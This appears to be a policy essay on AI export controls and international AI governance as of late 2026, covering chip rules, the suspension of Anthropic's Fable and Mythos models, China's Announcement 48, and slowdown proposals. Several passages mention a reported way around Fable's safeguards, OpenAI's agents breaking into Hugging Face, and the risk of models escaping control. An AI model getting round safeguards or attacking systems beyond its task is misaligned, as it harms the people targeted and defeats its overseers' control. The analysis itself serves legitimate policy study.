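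In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted countries into three groups, described in Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Buyers in 18 close allies could buy unlimited chips, unless their parent company was in an embargoed country. Officials would by default deny any application for Macau or the 23 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Every other country had a default limit of 790 million units of *total processing performance*, or TPP.

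A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit was therefore about 50,000 H100s per country. India and Switzerland had the same limit, although a country could have up to twice as many chips if its government made security commitments to Washington.

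The rule was also the first to put model weights under export control. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), it covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and officials would by default refuse licenses for every destination except the 18 allies. It did not cover open-weight models, which anyone worried about the number of holders would regard as the larger problem. But American export law generally does not restrict published information, and officials could hardly license a file that anyone can download.

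The United States had tried to control software before. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that in the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and open-source programs, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. Secret model weights are easier to contain than encryption was, because someone who learns the methods from a paper still needs enormous compute to produce a frontier model. Once a developer publishes the weights, they are much more like encryption in this respect.

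The diffusion rule was the closest American policy has come to the view that AI becomes more dangerous as more actors hold it. Whether or not a country was considered hostile, the rule could restrict its chip imports, as it did for Switzerland. The aim was to limit how many places could train advanced models without American supervision. Governments in the middle group resented the rule, and chip companies disliked it too. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

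### The rules on chips in December 2026

The Trump administration then loosened the controls on China itself. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, rather than presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the chips incur a 25% tariff as they pass through the United States. Chinese buyers may not use them for military purposes. The approval did not cover Nvidia's better chips, the Blackwell and Rubin lines, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

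These conditions depend on sellers being able to distinguish commercial buyers in China from the army, which the 2022 rule had treated as impossible. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, doubted that the government could enforce the conditions. In The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, he estimated that the rule could let in about two million chips, as much compute as a typical American frontier company owned. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so permitted sales could bring in three times as much compute as Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

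Far fewer chips arrived, mostly because the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy domestic processors and withheld approval for large imports. This left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

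The day before, the administration had released a rule to limit how far Chinese companies can rent advanced chips abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November and combines restrictions on goods, countries, users and uses. The American government also suspected one of these companies' suppliers, Singapore's Megaspeed, of diverting chips to China. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

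| Ground | What needs a licence | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Advanced AI chips, and servers containing them | Weaker chips |
| Destination | Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates | In the first five countries, shipments to American-owned companies that meet reporting rules; in the Emirates, deals between approved parties |
| End user | Supplying data centres that serve companies with a parent in China, Russia, Iran or another embargoed country | Supplying data centres that serve other companies, unless these pass the benefit on |
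| End use | Giving those companies more than 12 million TPP of remote computing | Computing used only to recommend products or content |

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre that would rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese drug company. But ByteDance could rent any number to recommend videos, provided the chips did nothing else and the exporter reported the arrangement. The government has said it fears faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on infrastructure and a shift in the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The exception for recommending videos fits those fears, but a drug developer could reasonably complain that the rest of the rule fits them less well.

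The rule also formally abolished the diffusion framework, including its control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The United States no longer has that general rule on who may receive the weights of a closed model, although it now has an elaborate rule on who may rent a chip.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. For years the bureau advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but the bill has not become law. The bureau now says its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, such as a data centre whose main customer is Chinese. National Law Review's *BIS Buys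 a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim that the prohibition had been there all along.

Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the rule's effect on Chinese developers is not yet visible. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia replied that other customers would buy the chips. China has promised countermeasures but has not named any.

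### Evasion and self-reliance

Smugglers and front companies have evaded controls on both end users and destinations. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that Huawei used shell companies to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make about two million components for its AI processors. TSMC was not supposed to supply Huawei, but it did not know who the customer was. In another case, a group trading as "Luxuriate Your Life" reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers from Dell and Supermicro and sent them to Malaysia, on their way to China.

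Regulators can respond to both. The November rule requires a licence before factories anywhere can transfer certain advanced chips for a designer the bureau has not approved or authorised, which would make Huawei's trick harder to repeat. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told The Cipher Brief that technology that checks a chip's location could make smuggling negligible. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it, and that people will get around any single point of control.

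A more fundamental objection is that the controls work against themselves, because a China that cannot buy American chips will learn to make its own. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that three years of restrictions failed to open a lasting gap between American and Chinese models, and that the gap in fact narrowed. They think the pressure may have forced Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of use in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. (OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, so its figures exaggerate China's share of the whole market.)

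Nobody knows how quickly the gap would have narrowed without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't prove that they failed. Chinese developers also had strong reasons to save compute by copying the leaders, with or without the controls. Sanders says the controls still impose a large extra burden on Chinese AI. Compute supports his claim better than model quality does, because China produces a small fraction of the chips America does, while its best models trail by months.

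China wanted its own chips before the controls began. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that Beijing will have spent well over $150 billion on semiconductors between 2014 and 2030, a programme that began eight years before the first AI chip rule. The controls may have increased the effort. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, calls that timetable "not credible" for the most advanced chips, because Chinese companies still can't build the machines needed to make them.

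The chips waiting in Hong Kong are the most useful evidence on this question. When the United States offered to sell China better chips than China could make, the Chinese government accepted some and held back most of them to protect its own industry. Perhaps it would have welcomed the chips before 2022, in which case the controls did push China towards self-reliance. But relaxing the controls has not made China dependent on American chips again.

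Selling chips and selling the machines that make them are also separate decisions. Someone who fears Chinese self-reliance could favour selling finished chips, which takes customers from Huawei, while refusing to sell the machines, which limits what Huawei can produce. Sanders considers the controls on machines the most important. Rasser argues that the controls buy time, and that what matters is how the United States and its allies use it.

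None of these measures does much to limit surveillance inside China, which can make enough chips of its own to read its citizens' messages. Chip controls are better at limiting how many large models a country can train and how many copies it can run.

### The order of 12 June 2026

A restriction on AI models tested control by nationality in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

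Anthropic had received an *is-informed letter*, in which the department tells a company that it needs a licence for transactions that the published rules may not cover. The department can send these letters without public notice or comment, and they usually name particular customers. In August 2022, Nvidia received one restricting sales of its best chips to China and Russia, weeks before the public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as familiar but the breadth of Anthropic's as unprecedented.

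The letter departed from earlier practice in several ways, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had previously controlled weights, but had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had held that using software on somebody else's server was not an export. One of the powers Commerce cited concerns foreign military intelligence in specified countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied worldwide. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, according to The Next Web (2026).

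Officials apparently acted because another company had told them of a way around Fable's safeguards, which were meant to block users from the hacking abilities of its underlying model, Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. Anthropic found that it exposed only minor, known weaknesses, which public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report suggesting a different worry, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

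Neither explanation justifies treating Americans differently from everyone else. If the worry was that anyone who knew the trick could use Fable to attack hospitals or banks, an American criminal could do as much damage as a foreign one. Yet the order would have let Americans keep using the model if Anthropic had been able to distinguish them from foreigners. For example, if Fable had 200 million users, 50 million of them American, and one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, a ban on foreigners would stop 150 attackers and leave 50. It would also take the model away from nearly 150 million people who meant no harm.

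If the worry was China, the order was much too broad. It treated a British bank, a Japanese university and Anthropic's own engineers the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. It may also have been too narrow, because the usual definition of "foreign" in the export rules excludes permanent residents. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore have used Fable, while a Canadian on a work visa could not. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that the government would sell advanced chips to China and bar Britain from the best models.

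The order also shut out many of the people who build American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading developers were born abroad. Some are now citizens or permanent residents, so the share affected would have been smaller, but a lasting ban could still have weakened the American lead.

A better defence of the order is that American police can arrest an American hacker but may be unable to arrest a hacker abroad. That would justify a rule based on where people are, but not one based on nationality, since the police can also arrest a foreigner in San Francisco.

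The government probably chose nationality as the criterion more because of the law available than because of any theory of danger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that, without a comprehensive federal law on AI, the government falls back on export controls and supply chain designations to regulate AI companies. A department that wants to stop a model quickly and has only an export statute to use must describe the problem in terms of foreigners. Some observers suspected another motive, since the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its military contract.

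The government relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable came back on 1 July with tighter safeguards for Americans and foreigners alike. The government had settled for changes to the model and to the company's conduct, which are a much better response than a licence for foreigners to a danger that doesn't depend on nationality.

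### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. Announcement 48, from the ministries of commerce and science, would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The proposal restricts exports mainly by item and partly by use, and it names no country.

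A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the world's ten best in certain capabilities.

The training threshold is the same as in the abandoned American diffusion rule. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that much computing power, according to ChinaTalk (2026). The size threshold matters more, since Kimi K3 and three other recent Chinese models exceed it. The ranking test is the vaguest because the draft does not say whose rankings count. Its measures include how often people use a model, so a mediocre but popular one might need a licence.

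Under the Chinese proposal, foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. Installing it on foreign servers would count as an export, although a Chinese company might get automatic approval to install it on servers it owned abroad. The American order in June did not distinguish between using a model and possessing it, so it cut off people who had never had the weights. For someone who worries about proliferation, the Chinese approach makes more sense, because a developer can monitor an API and close an account.

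Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases might qualify for automatic licences. It is less clear whether a developer would need permission to publish a new model's weights. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. It also points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. That could briefly speed up the spread of powerful models, which the rules are meant to slow.

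China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent non-state actors and other malicious groups from using the technology against infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It added that it was not targeting any country. Taken at face value, this is an argument about proliferation, and Washington could have made it too. Several entries fit this argument well, including a ban on exporting software that writes malicious code capable of attacking such systems, and a licence requirement for tools that find software flaws.

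Other entries would be of little use to terrorists, such as designs for memory chips and the methods of making solar cells that appear in the same announcement. ChinaTalk observes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that China leads in and can gain leverage from, such as rare-earth processing. The proposal would also require a licence for transfers of control to foreigners. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later forced the companies to undo the deal. China seems to be motivated by both commercial protection and security, and Xi Jinping has said he regards intellectual property as a matter of national security.

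The proposed list of restricted exports includes two kinds of software useful for surveillance: software that recognises people by their voices and some that translates minority languages. Like every export control, the proposal would restrict only sales abroad, so the exporting country's own government could still use both.

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. But one part has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, including under deals they had begun but not completed by that date.

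### Relocation and the view from other countries

The spyware market shows, over a longer period, what happens when governments control software by country and company. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added spyware to their lists of controlled exports. Some states never joined the arrangement and others enforced it loosely, so companies moved when one country tightened its rules, a pattern the Atlantic Council traced in a study of the market from 1992 to 2024. For example, the Israeli company QuaDream set up a subsidiary outside Israel to get around export controls and reach European customers. Founders whose companies attracted scrutiny often moved to new ones.

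The Atlantic Council concludes that controls tied to named countries and firms already lag behind the AI market. It wants governments to require disclosure of who owns each reseller and customer in the chain, track key individuals as well as companies, screen investment in offensive AI abroad, and bring allies under the same rules.

The comparison fits the buyers of AI better than the sellers. A spyware company may consist of a few dozen programmers who can move to another country in a month, while a frontier developer depends on data centres that can't be moved. But a customer can get around the restrictions with just a subsidiary that has an address in Singapore, as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have shown. The November chip rule is meant to prevent this by applying to buyers according to their ultimate parent company. That test works only if the seller can identify the parent, and it doesn't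 apply to accounts with OpenAI or Google. The Manus case suggests that moving abroad doesn't always work, at least against a government with other means of pressure.

The June order alarmed countries without a frontier developer for a different reason: their companies lost access to the models within hours, though these countries had done nothing to provoke it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and China built BeiDou.

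Few countries can afford to do the same with frontier AI, so many look for a second supplier. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects some to turn to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser list early signs of countries looking elsewhere. The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese developer promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. None of them could have produced a model that quickly, so the order gave them a way to promote their models more than a reason to build them. Singapore's national model also builds on Qwen.

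An opinion article in The American Conservative, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that the United States should withhold its best AI from rivals and sell it as widely as possible to everyone else. That would suit American companies, and it might keep some customers from turning to China. But customers would still fear that a later president might cut them off, because the more they relied on American models, the more they would lose.

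Chinese models don't remove the dependence either, because a government that has downloaded Kimi K3 has no right to the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing might restrict future releases, for instance if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Announcement 48 would give Beijing a legal means of imposing such restrictions.

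## Policies that apply to every holder: agreements, slower development and resilience

Export controls do nothing about an American surveillance programme, or about a model that escapes its developer in San Francisco. People worried about such dangers tend to propose measures that would bind or protect everyone, such as international agreements, slower development of frontier models and stronger defences against attack. Supporters of these measures still have to explain what happens if one country, usually assumed to be China, doesn't cooperate.

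### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend one policy towards great powers and another towards terrorists. They argue that a state racing for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails, because it may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its system and endangers everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project first, by spoiling its training runs, hacking its data centres or, in the extreme case, bombing them. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

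They recommend a policy of non-proliferation toward terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would keep chips and model weights from these groups and encourage AI companies to screen requests, much as companies that make DNA to order check for known pathogens. They also recommend that states strengthen their own AI industries, partly because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

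MAIM applies to any government, including the American one, so it suits people who think no state could be trusted with a monopoly on superintelligence. The non-proliferation policy depends on who the holder is. Combining the two makes sense if great powers respond to threats and terrorists don't, since a terrorist group has no data centre that a state could threaten to attack. But the combination offers little to someone whose main fear is the Chinese government, because it allows China to have powerful AI as long as nobody gets far ahead. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants might be the kind of bid for dominance that a rival would sabotage under MAIM.

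Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody would notice, but MAIM requires a state to detect a rival's project before it succeeds, and to have made clear in advance which projects it won't tolerate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves list these tasks among the "wicked problems" that have no clear solution. If a state had a 70% chance of detecting a secret project in time and a 70% chance of stopping it once detected, the project would still succeed about half the time. A leader who expected permanent dominance might accept those odds. A state could also start a war by bombing a data centre that turned out to be training a weather model.

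### Verified limits

A treaty could replace the threat of sabotage with inspections. The halt Scher examines would restrict both chips and research, because better methods would otherwise keep improving AI on the remaining chips. OpenAI and Anthropic could still sell their existing models but could not do research to make them more capable.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify compliance with the restrictions on research. Some have long been used elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a treaty organisation could similarly put auditors in AI companies. America's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also lists lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers'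 computers. These may trouble anyone who supports a halt partly because they fear surveillance.

For now, there are few enough people to watch. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers at roughly tens of thousands, and guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. Automation could make verification harder, since AI systems that do research are easier to copy and hide than scientists are. (Governments could at least monitor those systems with fewer legal and moral objections.)

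A government with a secret data centre would be among the hardest violators to catch. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. Demanding to search a Chinese or American military base would be at least as awkward, so countries might not use a strong inspection power in an AI treaty either.

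Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO cap the compute used to train a model, while some weaker states stay outside the agreement. The cap alone would not stop progress. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every nine months, as they once did in image recognition, then after three years a developer under a fixed cap could achieve results that would have required 16 times as much compute at the start.

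Finke recommends that the members set up an organisation at the start, which would specify the conditions for relaxing the cap after a fixed period. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. This protects against latecomers better than against members who cheat. Finke assumes that a great power that broke the agreement would mainly damage its reputation, which it may accept in return for a lead in AI.

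A less ambitious agreement would require models to be tested but would not restrict research. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that a neutral body set standards covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would test all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, against these standards, and the United States would bar sites such as Hugging Face from hosting foreign open-weight models that had not passed. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

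Testing of this kind would replace guesses based on a developer's nationality with evidence about its model. But anyone could retrain a certified open-weight model after the test, or download an uncertified one from a Chinese site. The test also can't show how a government will use a model that passes. A model that refuses to help with pathogens may still be very good at summarising people's messages for surveillance.

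### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less. Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China established a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.) They also agreed to a communication channel for incidents, but the fact sheet didn't specify who would run it or what would count as an incident. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two agreements.

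The leaders publicly disagreed about what they wanted from these talks. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, but Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

An incident channel could be useful no matter whose AI causes the trouble. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a quick call might persuade Chinese officials that nobody had ordered an attack. But a channel only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

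Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first promise would rule out a drone that chooses its own target, but the second might require only that a person order an invasion, after which drones could choose thousands of targets by themselves.

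Neither government has published a text showing which promise they made. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments' written accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden recorded a narrower promise, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

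A group of mostly smaller countries has agreed to more in writing. On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Britain and Japan took part in the talks but were not among these first signers. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them either, although Bessent joined the discussion for the United States.

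The signers of the Paris Call promised common methods for evaluating models, a public collection of the results and early warnings about serious incidents (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). Developers also promised to build in ways of shutting their systems down. But the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Because China did not sign, the agreement does little for people who fear a Chinese lead. It may do more about loss of control, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which did sign, make some of the most capable models.

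UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants every country to take part in managing AI risks. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for doing so within a year, with independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and that the companies building them must also be accountable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

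A framework open to everyone avoids naming an enemy, which should make it easier for China to accept. The American government is a more obvious obstacle, since Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Poorer countries complain instead that they have too little AI. Participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A basic level of computing power would not be enough to train a frontier model, which should reassure anyone who wants as few holders as possible.

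### Pacing the frontier

AI companies could also slow down before governments agree on a treaty. In September 2026 Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", meaning that companies would continue to develop AI but take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders check it. His two new reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about such failures from them. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

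His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
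3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. They would get desks, access badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei would start with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. Testing before release might come next, and perhaps eventually a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks any agreement must either have strong verification or be so limited that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. A general limit on the pace of AI would be much harder to agree on, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous.

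In the November sequel, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also regulate the pace of frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

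Amodei describes a danger that any developer could cause, but would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Bauschard sees a contradiction in this, and asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide its contest with China.

Even if every developer might lose control of a powerful system, there is a reason to limit an American slowdown. If it let a Chinese developer take the lead, the danger would move to China without going away. A risk that exists whoever controls the system is a good reason for everyone to slow down together, but a weaker reason for one country to slow down alone.

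More seriously, the length of the lead does not depend on how long safety work takes. If the work takes 18 months and the lead is seven months, developers who obeyed Amodei's limit would be 11 months short, however dangerous their models were. Amodei hopes to widen the lead over the next three to five years, but most of the extra time would come too late to help with agents capable of taking over the internet, which he fears could exist within 6 to 12 months of his essay.

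Two analyses suggest that the United States could slow down more than a lead of a few months seems to allow. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is compute, of which it has about nine times as much as China. If China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, the United States can match that and have 8.5 units left to run AI systems, 17 times China's remaining half unit. Parrack also doubts that racing is always faster, because safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months through forced pauses and a cancelled release.

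ChinaTalk distinguishes between two ways of slowing AI development. Limits on developers' compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer tests would shrink the lead little or not at all, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to copy. On this view, the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

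Parrack considers two possibilities that would weaken the argument. Export controls could fail, or China could pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. A slowdown meant to protect everyone might therefore depend on continuing to restrict China's access to chips, and China would have to tolerate the restrictions while negotiating the global part of Amodei's plan.

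### Trump, Beijing and Karpf

President Trump rejected the slowdown and called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. But that month he had leading executives sign a safety agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Amodei says the agreement recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. After Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

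The Chinese government dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt at containment. Xi's calls for human control of AI leave room for an agreement on safety, but they commit China to nothing specific.

Some American critics object to the people proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects AI evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

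Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, would probably soon apply for one of those jobs. Karpf thinks the money to match Anthropic's salaries would have to come from funders with a stake in the company.

Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and his November outline would make that requirement law. The outline answers the objection that only a government can make supervision work, provided that Congress passes and funds such a law. It doesn't answer Karpf's other objection, that an industry should not shape the rules it must follow. A law could partly address that too, for example by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators and by barring them for several years from joining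 the companies they inspect.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that governments can keep dangerous AI scarce for long. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she points out that as a capability gets cheaper to reproduce, governments trying to prevent its spread would have to control ever smaller amounts of compute, and eventually fairly ordinary computers. That would require intrusive surveillance and might still fail.

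Toner suggests making better use of what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. When a developer first builds a model that can hack into power stations, everyone else gets some warning. Power companies can use the following months to repair their systems, preferably with the same model's help. Anthropic did something like this when it gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

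The buffer has to be long enough for defenders to act. British government tests put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. If repairs take three months, defenders can finish before open-weight models catch up. If repairs take two years, attackers may have well over a year to use the widespread capability against systems that are still weak.

In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. In April, an anonymous group published a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit the flaw. In May, hackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many organisations had not installed the fix, although it had been available for two months.

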